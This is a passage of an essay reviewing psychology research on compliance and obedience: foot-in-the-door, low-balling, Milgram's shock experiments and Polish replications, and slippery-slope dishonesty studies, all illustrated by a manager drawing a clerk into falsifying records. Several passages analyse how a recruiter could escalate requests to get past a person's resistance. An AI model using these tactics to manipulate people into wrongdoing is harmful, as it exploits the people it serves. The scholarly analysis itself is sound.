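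Agreement also fell over those ten years, which makes the failure harder to interpret. Macmillan Learning doubts that any woman today would let half a dozen strange men search her house because of a phone call. If hardly anyone would consider the visit, answering a survey about soap first can't lead many people to agree, even if the technique still works for more ordinary requests. The same difficulty may arise with serious wrongdoing. In both 1966 experiments, about a fifth of people agreed to the target request with no preparation, but a recruiter who wants a signature on a false account may start from a much lower share.

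### Why a first step might work

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identifies six processes that a small first request may set off: self-perception, consistency, commitment, attributions, conformity and reactance. He argues that several operate at once and that their combined effects explain why the technique sometimes works, sometimes does nothing and sometimes backfires. This account is plausible but hard to refute, because processes that push in opposite directions can be combined to fit almost any result after the fact.

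Self-perception is the most studied explanation. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who grants a request may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". If so, the effect should disappear when people have an obvious outside reason for granting the first request. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues tested this in 1979 by asking people to talk on the telephone for five minutes about pedestrian safety, and offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Among people who had not been offered money, 64.3% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those who had been offered it and 45% of people who had not received a first call.

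Payment more than cancelled the effect, since people who had been offered money agreed less often than people who had had no preparation. This may be partly because the $1.50 led them to expect money for their time. The experiment didn't test what happens when a recruiter pays for every step. Such a recruiter can't count on self-perception, but may not need it.

A good reason for the first favour seems to weaken the technique the same way money does. Seymour Uranowitz asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag while he looked for something he had lost. A few minutes after he came back, another experimenter dropped a parcel nearby. When Uranowitz had been looking for a dollar bill, 80% of the women told the other experimenter about the parcel. When he had been looking for his wallet, 45% did, compared with 35% of women who had not watched a bag. Almost anyone would help a man who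 had lost his wallet, so people who do it learn little about their own character. The clerk's first favour seems closer to the lost-dollar case, because a form being two days late is a weak reason to falsify a date.

These experiments support self-perception only indirectly, because nobody measured what the participants thought of themselves. Donald Gorassini and James Olson did so in 1995. They had people spend five to ten minutes helping to prepare an experiment, then rate their own altruism, and then decide whether to take part in a much longer experiment. Helping raised both the ratings and the rate of agreement, but those who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to agree than people who had not helped. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, knew of only one experiment in which a changed self-image predicted agreement to the second request. In it, Burger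 and Caldwell had students write a short statement supporting homeless people and then immediately rate their own altruism. Dolinski suggests that rating themselves may make people think about their character, in which case their self-image might not change outside an experiment.

His main objection is about the days between the two requests. An experimenter who attributes a change in self-image to a small favour done several days earlier assumes that nothing else has happened to the person since. Dolinski asked twelve female students to write down every request they received over four days. They recorded 9.3 a day and granted 76% of them. Another twelve students, half of them men, sent a text message after each request for three days. They reported 11.8 a day and granted 62%. The average gap between the two requests in foot-in-the-door experiments is 4.4 days. At these rates, a participant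 would receive about 40 to 50 other requests in that time and refuse between 10 and 20. If every answer changed people's view of themselves, those refusals should undo the effect of one small favour.

This is a serious problem for the theory, but 24 students are a small sample, and many of their requests were for things like the time or directions. People may draw a conclusion about themselves from signing a petition but not from giving directions. Dolinski later proposed a version of self-perception that avoids the objection. In this version, people think about their character when a harder request makes them hesitate, rather than when they do the first favour. They then remember having agreed to something similar without pressure or payment. A manager could encourage this by mentioning the April form when asking for the altered figure in June.

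In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues got more people to agree to a request by first making a larger one that was refused. When they asked people to take a group of juvenile offenders to the zoo for two hours, just under 17% agreed. When they first asked for two hours of counselling a week for two years, everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Self-perception should have the opposite effect, because people who have just refused a request should see themselves as less helpful. People may have agreed because the smaller request seemed like a concession that deserved one in return. If so, self-perception can still occur, but the wish to return a concession can outweigh it.

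Consistency is a slightly different idea, since people can want to act as they did before without having changed their view of themselves. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much people cared about being consistent, then asked some of them three quick questions about television before asking everyone to answer a 50-item questionnaire. Among people who cared a lot about consistency, 66% agreed after the quick questions and 50% without them. Among the others, 68% agreed after the quick questions and 71% without them. With about 50 people in each of the first two groups, the 16-point gap is only suggestive. Even after the quick questions, people who cared a lot about consistency agreed only about as often as the others.

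Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, found the foot-in-the-door effect among students with a clear idea of who they were. These students were more willing to join a food drive for the homeless if they had earlier signed a letter about homelessness. The result fits the consistency explanation at least as well as the self-perception one, because people who already have a firm view of themselves have less reason to form a new one from signing a letter.

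The other processes are hard to separate from one another. Commitment is the feeling of being bound by having agreed, and attributions are people's explanations for their own compliance, such as a $1.50 payment. Conformity matters if a request suggests what other people do, for example when a canvasser says that most people on the street have signed. Reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to limit one's freedom, so it makes people less likely to agree.

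Robert Rittle (1981) proposed that helping changes people's view of what helping involves, an explanation that would apply to wrongdoing even if the clerk's self-image never changed. He arranged for some participants to meet a child struggling with a vending machine in the waiting room. Those who had helped the child rated their own altruism hardly any higher than other participants did, but they were less inclined to think that someone who helps a stranger could run into trouble. Dolinski reports the objection that most of them helped without being asked, so they had not granted a request. The lesson would still be useful to a recruiter, because a clerk who backdates a form and hears nothing more about it may well conclude that falsifying records is safer than it seemed.

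### When the same person comes straight back

In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had people who had agreed to a small request hear a larger one either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. Three of the four combinations raised agreement above that of people who heard only the large request. Agreement fell below that level when the same person made the large request immediately. Reactance is a natural explanation, since people may suspect a trick when someone gets a favour and immediately asks for a bigger one.

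Answering a few easy questions can make people more likely to agree to a larger request. Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues had a young woman ask men in the street to take home a 45-question survey about food, and 30% agreed. When she first asked them eight simple questions about odd jobs, chosen so that nearly all the answers would be "no", 60% agreed to take the survey. When nearly all the answers were "yes", over 83% did. The same woman made both requests in a single conversation. Dolinski notes that Guéguen and colleagues reported only how many men agreed, not how many returned the survey, so some may have said yes just to end the conversation.

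The purpose of the request may matter too. Reingen and Kernan (1979) tested the technique with a commercial request for information. It worked better than starting with a request large enough to be refused, but the rate at which people actually complied was not significantly different from the rate with no earlier request. Perhaps people feel less generous towards a business, or expect it to manipulate them. A manager who asks a colleague for a favour would avoid that suspicion, and can also leave two months between requests.

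### Raising the cost after someone has agreed

The manager could also begin with the main request and hide part of what it involves. Suppose the clerk agrees to stay late on Friday to help close the books, and an hour later the manager mentions that this will mean altering a figure. This is low-balling, in which the requester gets someone's agreement and then makes the same course of action more burdensome. The standard example is a car salesperson who agrees on a price and then claims to have discovered that the car will cost $500 more. In the foot-in-the-door technique, the small request is a separate one, which the person has usually carried out before the larger one comes up.

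Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 published comparisons with 1,749 participants. After a low-ball, 53.7% agreed to the full cost, compared with 32.6% of people who heard it at the outset, so low-balling multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.4. The true effect may be smaller, because they searched only academic journals, and experiments that fail are less likely to be published. Results also varied widely. In one comparison from 1979, 5% agreed after a low-ball and 20% without one. In an experiment by Joule (1987), 75% agreed after a low-ball, but only one person in 24 agreed when told the full cost from the start. Joule's result is especially relevant to wrongdoing because it suggests that people can be led to accept something that hardly anyone would accept if asked openly.

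The clerk may feel bound to the task or to the manager, or may not want to look unreliable. Burger and Caputo think all three probably contribute. In two experiments by Burger and Petty, low-balling worked less well or not at all when someone else announced the worse terms, which suggests that people feel they owe something to the person they said yes to. Low-balling therefore suits a workplace, where the same manager can make the request and change its terms, and the clerk will have to keep seeing that manager. It also seems to depend on free choice, since Cialdini and colleagues found that it worked only when people had felt free to refuse the original request. A manager who orders the clerk to stay late therefore loses some of the advantage.

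The cost must not rise too far at once. In 1989 Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked people to give the American Cancer Society $2 in total, but asked some of them for a smaller amount first:

| First amount | Increase to $2 | Gave $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 33% | 40.5% |
| $1.00 | 100% | 18.9% |
| $0.50 | 300% | 10.8% |
| $2.00 from the start | none | 26.3% |

Only the smallest increase brought in more donors than asking for $2 outright. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, but other experiments show a similar pattern. Across the five comparisons in which the request grew by at least half, 27.6% agreed after a low-ball and 35.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Low-balling failed to raise agreement in four of these five comparisons but raised it in all the other comparisons.

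Small increases could still add up, as they could with the clerk's stock figures. Eight increases of a third, the size that worked for the cancer charity, would multiply the original cost by ten. But these experiments raised the cost only once, so they can't show whether people would accept the eighth increase as readily as the first. Many would probably have noticed the pattern by then.

The size of the jump seems to matter less in the foot-in-the-door technique. The women in Palo Alto went from answering a few questions about soap to letting six men look through their cupboards, and meta-analyses have found that the difficulty of the first request makes relatively little difference. Perhaps people who receive two separate requests don't think of one as a worse version of the other. A low-ball makes that comparison easy, since the person knows what they had agreed to pay.

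### What people were agreeing to

Almost all the requests in this research were harmless or charitable. People signed petitions, wore stickers, watched bags and gave small sums to fight cancer. The visit in Palo Alto was intrusive and the road-safety sign was ugly, but the burden fell on the people who agreed. Nobody had to decide whether to hurt someone else or had reason to fear the police.

That could make these experiments a poor guide to harmful projects, particularly if the technique depends on self-perception. Someone who signs a petition can conclude that they are public-spirited, which is pleasant to believe. A clerk would find it unpleasant to conclude that they are someone who falsifies records, and can avoid doing so by blaming the manager. In that case the April form, like the favour for the man who had lost his wallet, should do little to prepare the clerk for the next request.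 The clerk may also be alarmed at having done wrong and become more careful, a possibility that a 2024 meta-analysis of moral sequences tests more directly.

The feeling of owing something to the person who asks may carry over better, because the clerk doesn't have to take pride in the act to feel it. The discovery that nothing bad happened last time may also carry over better. Dolinski, drawing on work by Gilbert (1981), says that totalitarian regimes use the foot-in-the-door technique extensively, rarely demanding extremely immoral acts at first and increasing their demands over time. But those regimes can also punish people who refuse, which none of the experimenters could do, so the people they rule may comply more over time because of fear rather than the order of the requests.

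## How obedience experiments raise the harm in small steps

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments resemble a harmful project much more closely than the petition and bag-watching studies do. Participants believed they were giving a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, and the man giving the orders could not punish them for refusing. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports on 40 men whom Milgram recruited around New Haven for what he called a study of memory and learning at Yale. He paid each of them $4.50 and told them they could keep the money whatever happened after they arrived.

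Each man met a second volunteer, who was really an accountant working for Milgram. They drew slips to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips read "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. The experimenter strapped him into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then read pairs of words aloud, tested the learner on them, and had to give him a shock for every wrong answer. No current reached the learner, but each teacher first got a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

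The shock generator had a row of 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The teacher had to move up one switch after each wrong answer and announce the voltage before pressing it. The learner got about three answers wrong for every one he got right.

| Switches | Volts | Label on the panel | What the learner did | Men who stopped after a shock in this range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
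| 1–4 | 15–60 | Slight Shock | answered silently, by switch | 0 |
| 5–8 | 75–120 | Moderate Shock | the same | 0 |
| 9–12 | 135–180 | Strong Shock | the same | 0 |
| 13–16 | 195–240 | Very Strong Shock | the same | 0 |
| 17–20 | 255–300 | Intense Shock | pounded on the wall at 300, then stopped answering | 5 |
| 21–24 | 315–360 | Extreme Intensity Shock | pounded again at 315, then nothing | 8 |
| 25–28 | 375–420 | Danger: Severe Shock | nothing | 1 |
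| 29–30 | 435–450 | XXX | nothing | 0 (26 finished) |

When a man hesitated, the experimenter gave four set replies in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". He started again from the first each time the man balked anew, and ended the session only if the man still refused after the fourth. The prods were not tied to particular voltages, but most men turned to the experimenter for guidance at 300 volts, when the pounding started. He told them to count silence as a wrong answer, so the series continued after the learner stopped taking part.

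Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) pressed every switch. Many of them sweated, trembled and dug their fingernails into their flesh. An observer watched a businessman push his fist into his forehead and mutter "Oh God, let's stop it", and then obey to the end. This distress strongly suggests that the men were not happy to hurt someone, but it doesn't show that they would have refused if the experimenter had asked for 450 volts at the start. An explanation based on gradual entrapment requires that they would have refused.

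### Why the steps might matter

Gilbert argued in 1981 that the gradual increase in the shocks explained much of the obedience. A 15-volt shock does little more than signal a mistake, so it would be odd to refuse to give one. By the time the shocks are strong enough to hurt, the teacher has been complying for a while. Because the voltage rises in even steps, he has no obvious place to stop. If he refuses to give 165 volts, he has to explain, at least to himself, why 150 was all right. Milgram also thought that breaking off would mean admitting that the earlier shocks had been wrong.

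Two details of the procedure make the start even gentler than Gilbert's description suggests. Each teacher first did a practice run of ten words, in which he gave seven shocks of up to 105 volts. He then went back to 15 volts, so the first seven switches of the real series only repeated what he had just done. Also, because every step adds 15 volts, each is proportionally smaller than the one before. The second switch doubles the voltage of the first, but the step from 300 to 315 volts adds only 5%. From the third switch on, no step adds more than a third, which is the increase that donors to the cancer charity accepted after a low-ball.

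On the other hand, Milgram's men could see where the series led, so if the steps trapped them, it was not by hiding the stronger shocks to come. All 30 switches were in front of them from the beginning, including the ones marked "Danger: Severe Shock", whereas the clerk who backdates a form in April does not yet know about the false account. A teacher might have hoped that the learner would do well enough to keep the shocks low, but the learner's seven mistakes in ten practice words gave him little reason to.

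Milgram's experiment can't show whether the small steps mattered, because every participant went through them. He had no comparison group of men who were asked to give a strong shock at the start. The closest he came was to describe the procedure to 14 Yale psychology students and ask how many of 100 people would continue to the strongest shock. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 3 and averaged 1.2. This shows that people expect others to refuse, but Milgram pointed out that the students were far removed from the actual situation.

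### Asking for a strong shock at once

In 2016 Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, of SWPS University in Poland, published the comparison that Milgram's design lacked. They tested what happens when the experimenter starts by asking for a single shock of 150 volts, instead of working up to it from 15. If Gilbert was right, many people who would have reached 150 volts by steps should refuse when it is the first request.

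The test did not support Gilbert's interpretation. A year later, Grzyb and Dolinski (2017) cited it in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* when they wrote that the interpretation had not been "demonstrated empirically yet". They still found the idea useful for thinking about Nazi Germany, and suggested that someone who had painted a star on a Jewish shop window was easier to persuade to throw a stone through it. This example illustrates the idea but cannot test it, because we cannot observe what people would have done without the early steps.

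Their result counts against the first half of Gilbert's argument, that a harmless start wins people over. In their experiments, usually around nine in ten people go up to 150 volts in steps. The steps could explain much of this only if many people refused to give the same shock when asked for it outright, and the test gave no good evidence that they do. A respectable professor saying that the experiment requires the shock may be enough to make people give it. In that case, most people who give 150 volts have not been gradually entrapped, since they would have given the shock without the earlier steps.

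The Polish team's experiments could easily have missed a smaller effect, because they tend to have 20 to 40 people in each condition. If 90% of people agree after the steps, an experiment with 40 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference only when agreement without the steps is a little over 60% or lower. Most effects in the foot-in-the-door research were smaller than that.

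Comparing the two groups is also complicated because someone who works up to 150 volts hears the learner's complaints on the way, while someone who starts there has heard none. The steps may make people more committed but also more aware of what they are doing, and these effects could cancel out. Similarly, when a manager leads the clerk along in steps, each request gives the clerk another chance to notice something wrong.

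The more serious limitation of the one-shock test is that it uses only 150 volts, the tenth of the 30 switches. Gilbert's argument seems most plausible for the upper part of the scale, where the shocks are labelled dangerous and the learner has gone silent. Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure, so experimenters can't ask someone to start at 450 volts. The test therefore doesn't show whether the small steps lead people to continue from 150 volts to 450.

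### Where people stop

*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) describes the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, in which the teacher heard the learner's pain and objections from a tape recorder. The learner first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Again, 65% of teachers went to 450 volts.

In 2008, Dominic Packer reanalyzed data from eight of Milgram's experiments and found that people who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts. In experiments where fewer people obeyed to the end, more had stopped at 150 volts, a pattern he found at no other voltage. The learner's cries grew steadily worse after that, but there was no similar cluster of refusals. Packer concluded that those who stopped thought the learner's right to leave outweighed the experimenter's orders.

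The cluster of refusals at 150 volts supports the idea of a stopping point because the step from 135 to 150 volts is no bigger than any other. If people compared each shock only with the one before, they would have no particular reason to stop there. But the kind of act changes at 150 volts because the learner, who had agreed to take part, withdraws, and a teacher who continues is hurting him without his agreement.

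The 1963 results fit this explanation well, since both the learner's protest and the refusals began higher up the scale in that experiment. The learner made no protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall, and nobody stopped at 150 or anywhere else below 300. After the pounding began, nine of the 40 men refused one of the next two switches. Of the other 31, only five refused any of the last eight.

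The labels on the panel had far less effect. Of the 28 men who reached 360 volts, only one refused to cross into "Danger: Severe Shock", and nobody stopped at "XXX". This surprised Milgram's colleagues, who had expected few people to go past "Very Strong Shock". It suggests that a written warning does little to stop people when the victim's behaviour stays the same, although most of the men whom a label might have deterred may already have left by then.

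Jerry Burger designed a version of the experiment that an ethics committee would accept by stopping the session just after the learner's demand to be let out at 150 volts. In one of Milgram's experiments with audible protests, 33 of 40 people (82.5%) had gone past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 (79%) had continued to the end. Burger reasoned that he could therefore use the number of people willing to continue past that point to estimate how many would have finished. In his 2009 replication, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to continue after the learner's demand. This is a lower percentage than in Milgram's experiment, but with groups this small the difference could be chance.

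Among the 33 people who went past 150 volts, only about one in 85 stopped at each later switch, on average. Ignoring the learner's plea once may have made it easier to ignore the next. Selection would also produce this pattern. If the people most troubled by the plea left at 150 volts, those who remained would be less likely to stop, even if the experience hadn't changed them. Neither Packer's analysis nor Burger's replication distinguishes between these explanations.

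If a victim's protest is the main stopping point, a recruiter would benefit from keeping the victim quiet or out of earshot. The clerk's manager doesn't need to do this, because the bank doesn't know that anyone is deceiving it and so has nothing to protest. The clerk may reach December without encountering anything like the pounding on the wall.

### Ten buttons in Poland

Dolinski, Grzyb and others have used the shortened procedure many times. Their 2017 paper, *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, found obedience about as high as Milgram had. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 90% of the 80 participants pressed the last of ten buttons. Three times as many people refused when the learner was a woman as when the learner was a man, but this was only six people against two.

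This 90% is less alarming than it looks next to Milgram's 65%, because everyone in his 1963 experiment passed the tenth switch and the hard part of the series came later. It also isn't comparable with Burger's 70%, which counts people who were willing to go on after the learner asked to leave. Grzyb and Dolinski deliberately left that demand out of a recent Polish experiment to spare the participants stress (*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 2025). The learner cried out in pain but never asked to be released. That removes the event at which people are most likely to stop, so these experiments probably overstate how many people would continue past a clear protest.

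In their 2017 experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski told half of 40 participants that they would later swap places with the learner, who would then shock them. They expected this to make people more careful. But 18 of the 20 who expected to swap pressed all ten buttons, compared with 17 of the other 20. In an unpublished 1976 dissertation, Constanzo had found much the same with 96 American students. Perhaps the prospect of revenge made so little difference because few people thought that far ahead. Of the five who refused, one stopped at the fourth button, one at the seventh and three at the eighth, as the cries were getting louder. Hardly anyone else hesitated, and in four cases a single "Please continue" was enough.

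### Orders from another room

In one variation, Milgram had the experimenter leave after the first instructions and give the rest of his orders by telephone. Only nine of 40 people then went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 when he stayed in the room. Some participants gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. They evidently wanted to avoid both hurting the learner and arguing with the experimenter.

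The variation also limits how much the steps can explain. The telephone group faced the same 30 switches, 15 volts apart, but most of them stopped before the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% went to the maximum. It identified eight influences on obedience, including how directive the experimenter was, how far he was from the teacher, and whether other people pressed the teacher to disobey. The graded series can't explain differences between these conditions if all of them used it. At most, the steps are a background cause that has little effect without an authority close by. When Milgram let 40 teachers choose the level, only one used the highest switch.

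Dolinski and Grzyb later varied the participant's distance from both the experimenter and the learner within a single experiment, which Milgram had not done. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) gives the results for 160 people, randomly assigned to four room arrangements. When the experimenter sat with the participant, 69 of 80 people (86%) pressed all ten buttons, compared with 59 of 80 (74%) when he sat elsewhere. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The learner's position seemed to matter slightly more, as 57 of 80 obeyed with the learner in the room and 70 of 80 when he was behind a wall.

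The experimenter's absence had a much smaller effect here than in Milgram's telephone variation. One reason may be that the session ended at 150 volts, before most of Milgram's participants had to decide whether to continue. Dolinski and Grzyb think people in these experiments want to avoid both hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, and tend to spare whichever person is nearer.

### Did they believe the shocks were real?

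Milgram was confident that nearly all his participants believed the shocks were real. In 1963 he asked them how painful the last few had been for the learner, on a scale from 1 to 14, and the average answer was 13.42. Gina Perry, one of the *Meta-Milgram* team, has used his archive to challenge this. In 2020 she and three colleagues published an analysis by Milgram's assistant that had never appeared in print. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were hurting the learner gave weaker shocks, on average, than people who had doubts.

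If many of those who obeyed doubted that the shocks were real, the 65% obedience rate overestimates how many people would do real harm on orders. But the figures can't show that doubt led them to obey, because someone who has just given a screaming man 450 volts has a strong reason to say afterwards that he never quite believed it. In the 2025 Polish experiment, nobody expressed doubt at the debriefing, but the participants had gone only to 150 volts and had less to excuse.

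*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) also criticizes the original research more broadly. It draws on historical work suggesting that Milgram adjusted his procedure until it produced high rates of obedience, and argues that he then reported the results selectively. This is a good reason not to treat the 65% obedience rate as a fact about human nature. The criticism matters less for the study of entrapment, since a recruiter would also keep adjusting the steps until they worked.

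Some doubt about the harm is also normal in real cases. The clerk can believe that the firm will repay the loan, as Milgram's participants could believe that a university wouldn't let anyone come to harm. Even participants who were sure the shocks were real had the experimenter's promise that there would be no permanent damage.

### Did they believe in the science?

In his 1974 book, Milgram settled on the explanation that people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people do terrible things when they identify with an authority who presents those things as virtuous. On this view, Milgram's participants continued for as long as they cared more about helping science than about the learner.

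The fourth prod, "You have no other choice," gives this view some support. It is the only prod that is plainly an order, and people who heard it generally refused to go on. If they were obeying blindly, an order should have made them continue. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that this prod also contradicts the promise that participants could leave at any time. Their own participants had signed a form with that promise, but Milgram reported in 1963 that he told the men only that the money was theirs whatever happened, so the reply applies better to the Polish experiments than to his.

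*Shock Treatment* (2015) restaged several of Milgram's conditions with 14 professional actors, who developed characters but didn't know what would happen. All of them went to at least 195 volts, and the average maximum was 301. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner went further. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the participants were actors playing parts.

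Attempts to change how much people identify with the science have had mixed results. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, described an online task as either neuroscience or social science, assuming that people see neuroscience as more scientific. People in the neuroscience group continued for longer in two studies, but a third study did not replicate the result. Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, used the shock procedure itself. They told some participants that the research was scientific and others that it was for marketing, and held some sessions outside a university. Neither change significantly affected obedience. People seem unlikely to shock a stranger out of commitment to market research, so belief in science is probably not necessary for obedience, even if it helps.

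Feeling close to the learner seems to matter more. Grzyb told Sankowska-Nazarewicz, in *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, that he and Dolinski had tested about 700 people in 15 variations. He said the best way to reduce obedience was to persuade the teacher that the learner's opinions were almost identical to his own. About half then refused to continue. In the 2025 experiment with Dolinski, participants who had spent eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables refused more often (nine of 40 against four of 40). The difference was not significant, but they did need more prods.

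For the clerk, identification would mean believing in the firm. A clerk who thinks the false account will save 30 jobs may not need small steps, and might have signed it in April. The better identification explains someone's behavior, the less reason there is to call them entrapped.

### The cost of saying no

Russell and Künstler (2024) think many people went on because they dreaded a face-to-face confrontation with the experimenter. Milgram had also noticed that his participants were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report that an average of 11.25% of people obeyed to the end in Milgram's conditions where they could stop without starting a confrontation, and 54.61% in those where they could not. The gap may be exaggerated, since those conditions also differed in other ways and were grouped decades after the experiments, but it is very large.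 The telephone variation also fits the explanation closely, because someone who quietly presses a lower switch avoids both harming the learner and arguing with the experimenter.

This explanation also shows how small steps could keep a teacher going without changing his self-image. Suppose that confronting the experimenter is as unpleasant for him as giving five shocks. If he compares stopping now with going all the way, he should stop whenever more than five switches remain, so with 30 ahead he should refuse at once. But he may weigh only the immediate choice and ignore the confrontation he is putting off. One more shock is less unpleasant than a confrontation now, so he presses the switch, and he faces the same choice at the next one. Once fewer than five switches are left, finishing is less unpleasant than confronting the experimenter. The economist George Akerlof made a similar argument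 in 1991, when he compared Milgram's participants to people who keep putting off an unpleasant task.

If the small steps fully explained obedience, more people should have refused in the one-shock test, which asked for 150 volts at once instead of reaching it in ten steps. Participants may have found confronting the experimenter so unpleasant that they complied anyway, or they may not have thought 150 volts was very harmful. By the same argument, the difference between asking at once and asking in steps should be much bigger at 450 volts.

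It also helps explain why so few people in the Polish experiments left, although all of them had signed a form saying they could. A right to withdraw doesn't make it any less awkward to tell a professor to his face that his experiment is wrong. Grzyb would like to run a version in which participants can end the session by pressing a large red button in front of them. He expects the vast majority would press it, but Milgram's students were badly wrong when they predicted how people would behave in the original experiment.

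## Whether small wrongs lead to larger ones

In the obedience experiments, someone was always there to urge people on. The clerk could get from a backdated form to a false account with much less urging if committing a small wrong makes a larger one easier. Psychologists who study dishonesty call this effect a slippery slope. A history of small wrongs before a big one isn't enough to show it, because selection would produce the same history. Researchers have therefore tried to produce the effect in experiments, with conflicting results.

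### Repeating the same wrong

Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, gave 55 people in London many chances to lie for money. Participants saw photographs of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner by computer how much each jar held. They believed the partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, trusted them to be as accurate as possible, but the payments sometimes rewarded them for exaggerating. Exaggeration benefited the participant at the partner's expense in one block of 60 trials, both of them in another, and the partner at the participant's expense in a third. Participants also judged the same jars when accuracy paid best, so the experimenters could estimate the size of each later lie.

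On average, people exaggerated by £7.11 when this hurt their partner and by £12.84 when it helped them both. They hardly lied when it would cost them money. When they gained from lying, their lies grew over the 60 trials. The average lie on each trial correlated with the trial number at 0.66 when lying hurt the partner and at 0.83 when both gained.

Those correlations make the growth look more regular than it was for any one person, because averaging over 55 people removes most of the noise. The effect is more modest in the tests on individual trends, where the average trend was about 0.46 standard deviations above zero when the partner lost and 0.30 when both gained. If individual trends follow a bell curve, between 60% and 70% of people told bigger lies as they went on.

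This is still good evidence that people changed. Everyone completed all the trials, so the growth in lying can't be due to scrupulous participants leaving. Someone who overstated a jar's contents by £10 near the end could also have done so on the first trial, and nobody had asked them to exaggerate more in between. The experimenters told participants that the money at stake would vary from trial to trial and gave them no results along the way, so people weren't responding to growing rewards either.

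In a follow-up with 25 people, each lie benefited either the participant or the partner and had no effect on the other. Both kinds started at similar levels, but only the self-serving lies grew. They grew even when the profitable lie was to understate the amount, so people were probably not just tired or drifting towards higher numbers. This result fits poorly with the clerk's story, because the clerk backdated the form as a favour. If the same pattern holds in an office, favours for the manager should not grow by themselves until the clerk has something to gain, such as keeping a job.

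Garrett and colleagues think the lies grew because people got used to the discomfort of lying. They cite a 1964 experiment in which students who responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. They scanned 25 of their own participants to look for a fading emotional response, concentrating on the amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to emotional events. A self-serving lie of a given size produced a smaller response later in the block than earlier. When the response per pound of exaggeration fell from one trial to the next, the following lie tended to be larger.

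The size of the current lie is part of both quantities in that last comparison, which can make them correlate by arithmetic alone. To check the result, Garrett and colleagues matched people's scans with other people's lies 1,000 times, and more than 95% of those runs failed to reproduce it. But 25 people is a small sample, and amygdala activity isn't a direct measure of guilt. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, said in Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* that the results needed replication in a larger sample.

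The participants may also have learned that lying was safe, since nobody challenged them for 60 trials. This would explain why lies grew only when there was something to gain from them, and wouldn't require any change in how lying felt.

Lies don't always grow with repetition. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* reports a slight decline in lying over time in its first experiment, though the analysis was exploratory. One proposed reason is that this experiment paid for every correct trial, whereas Garrett and colleagues paid for one trial chosen at random. Participants paid for every correct trial may have got used to the money as quickly as they got used to lying.

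Killing can increase with repetition too. In experiments published in 2007, people who had killed some bugs went on to kill more, but the experimenter may have seemed more approving of killing in some groups than in others. In *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, Martens and Kosloff (2012) removed this difference by giving everyone the same instructions. Participants spent 12 seconds putting bugs into a grinder, which did not kill them, and then did it again. Those who believed they were killing the bugs put in more the second time. Those who knew it was a simulation did not, so practice alone doesn't explain the increase, unless this second group was already working as fast as it could.

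### A large temptation with or without smaller ones first

The jar and grinder studies show people doing more of the same thing. The clerk would have to move from backdating a form to a different act, signing a false account. A manager would want to know whether a clerk who has backdated a form is more likely to sign than one who is asked to sign outright.

In *The slippery slope* (2015), Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues compared gradually increasing temptations with abrupt ones and concluded that the gradual kind leads to more cheating. Unlike in the jar experiment, the rewards for dishonesty rose as people went on. The researchers attribute the effect to moral disengagement, or finding reasons why one's usual standards don't apply. Ordóñez gives "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it" as examples in an account by UNC Kenan-Flagler, the University of North Carolina's business school. Someone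 who accepts such an excuse for a small wrong can use it again for a slightly bigger one. This process seems easy to interrupt, at least in a laboratory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the researchers prevented cheating in one experiment by having people think about the risks just before they could cheat.

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found the opposite for bribery in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. In their first experiment, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for a $120,000 contract. Each company had $50,000 to bid with, the higher bid won, and equal bids split the contract. Some students could invite the official awarding the contract on a private vacation, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, which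 gave them an advantage only some of the time, and later add the vacation to make it certain. Both routes cost the same in total.

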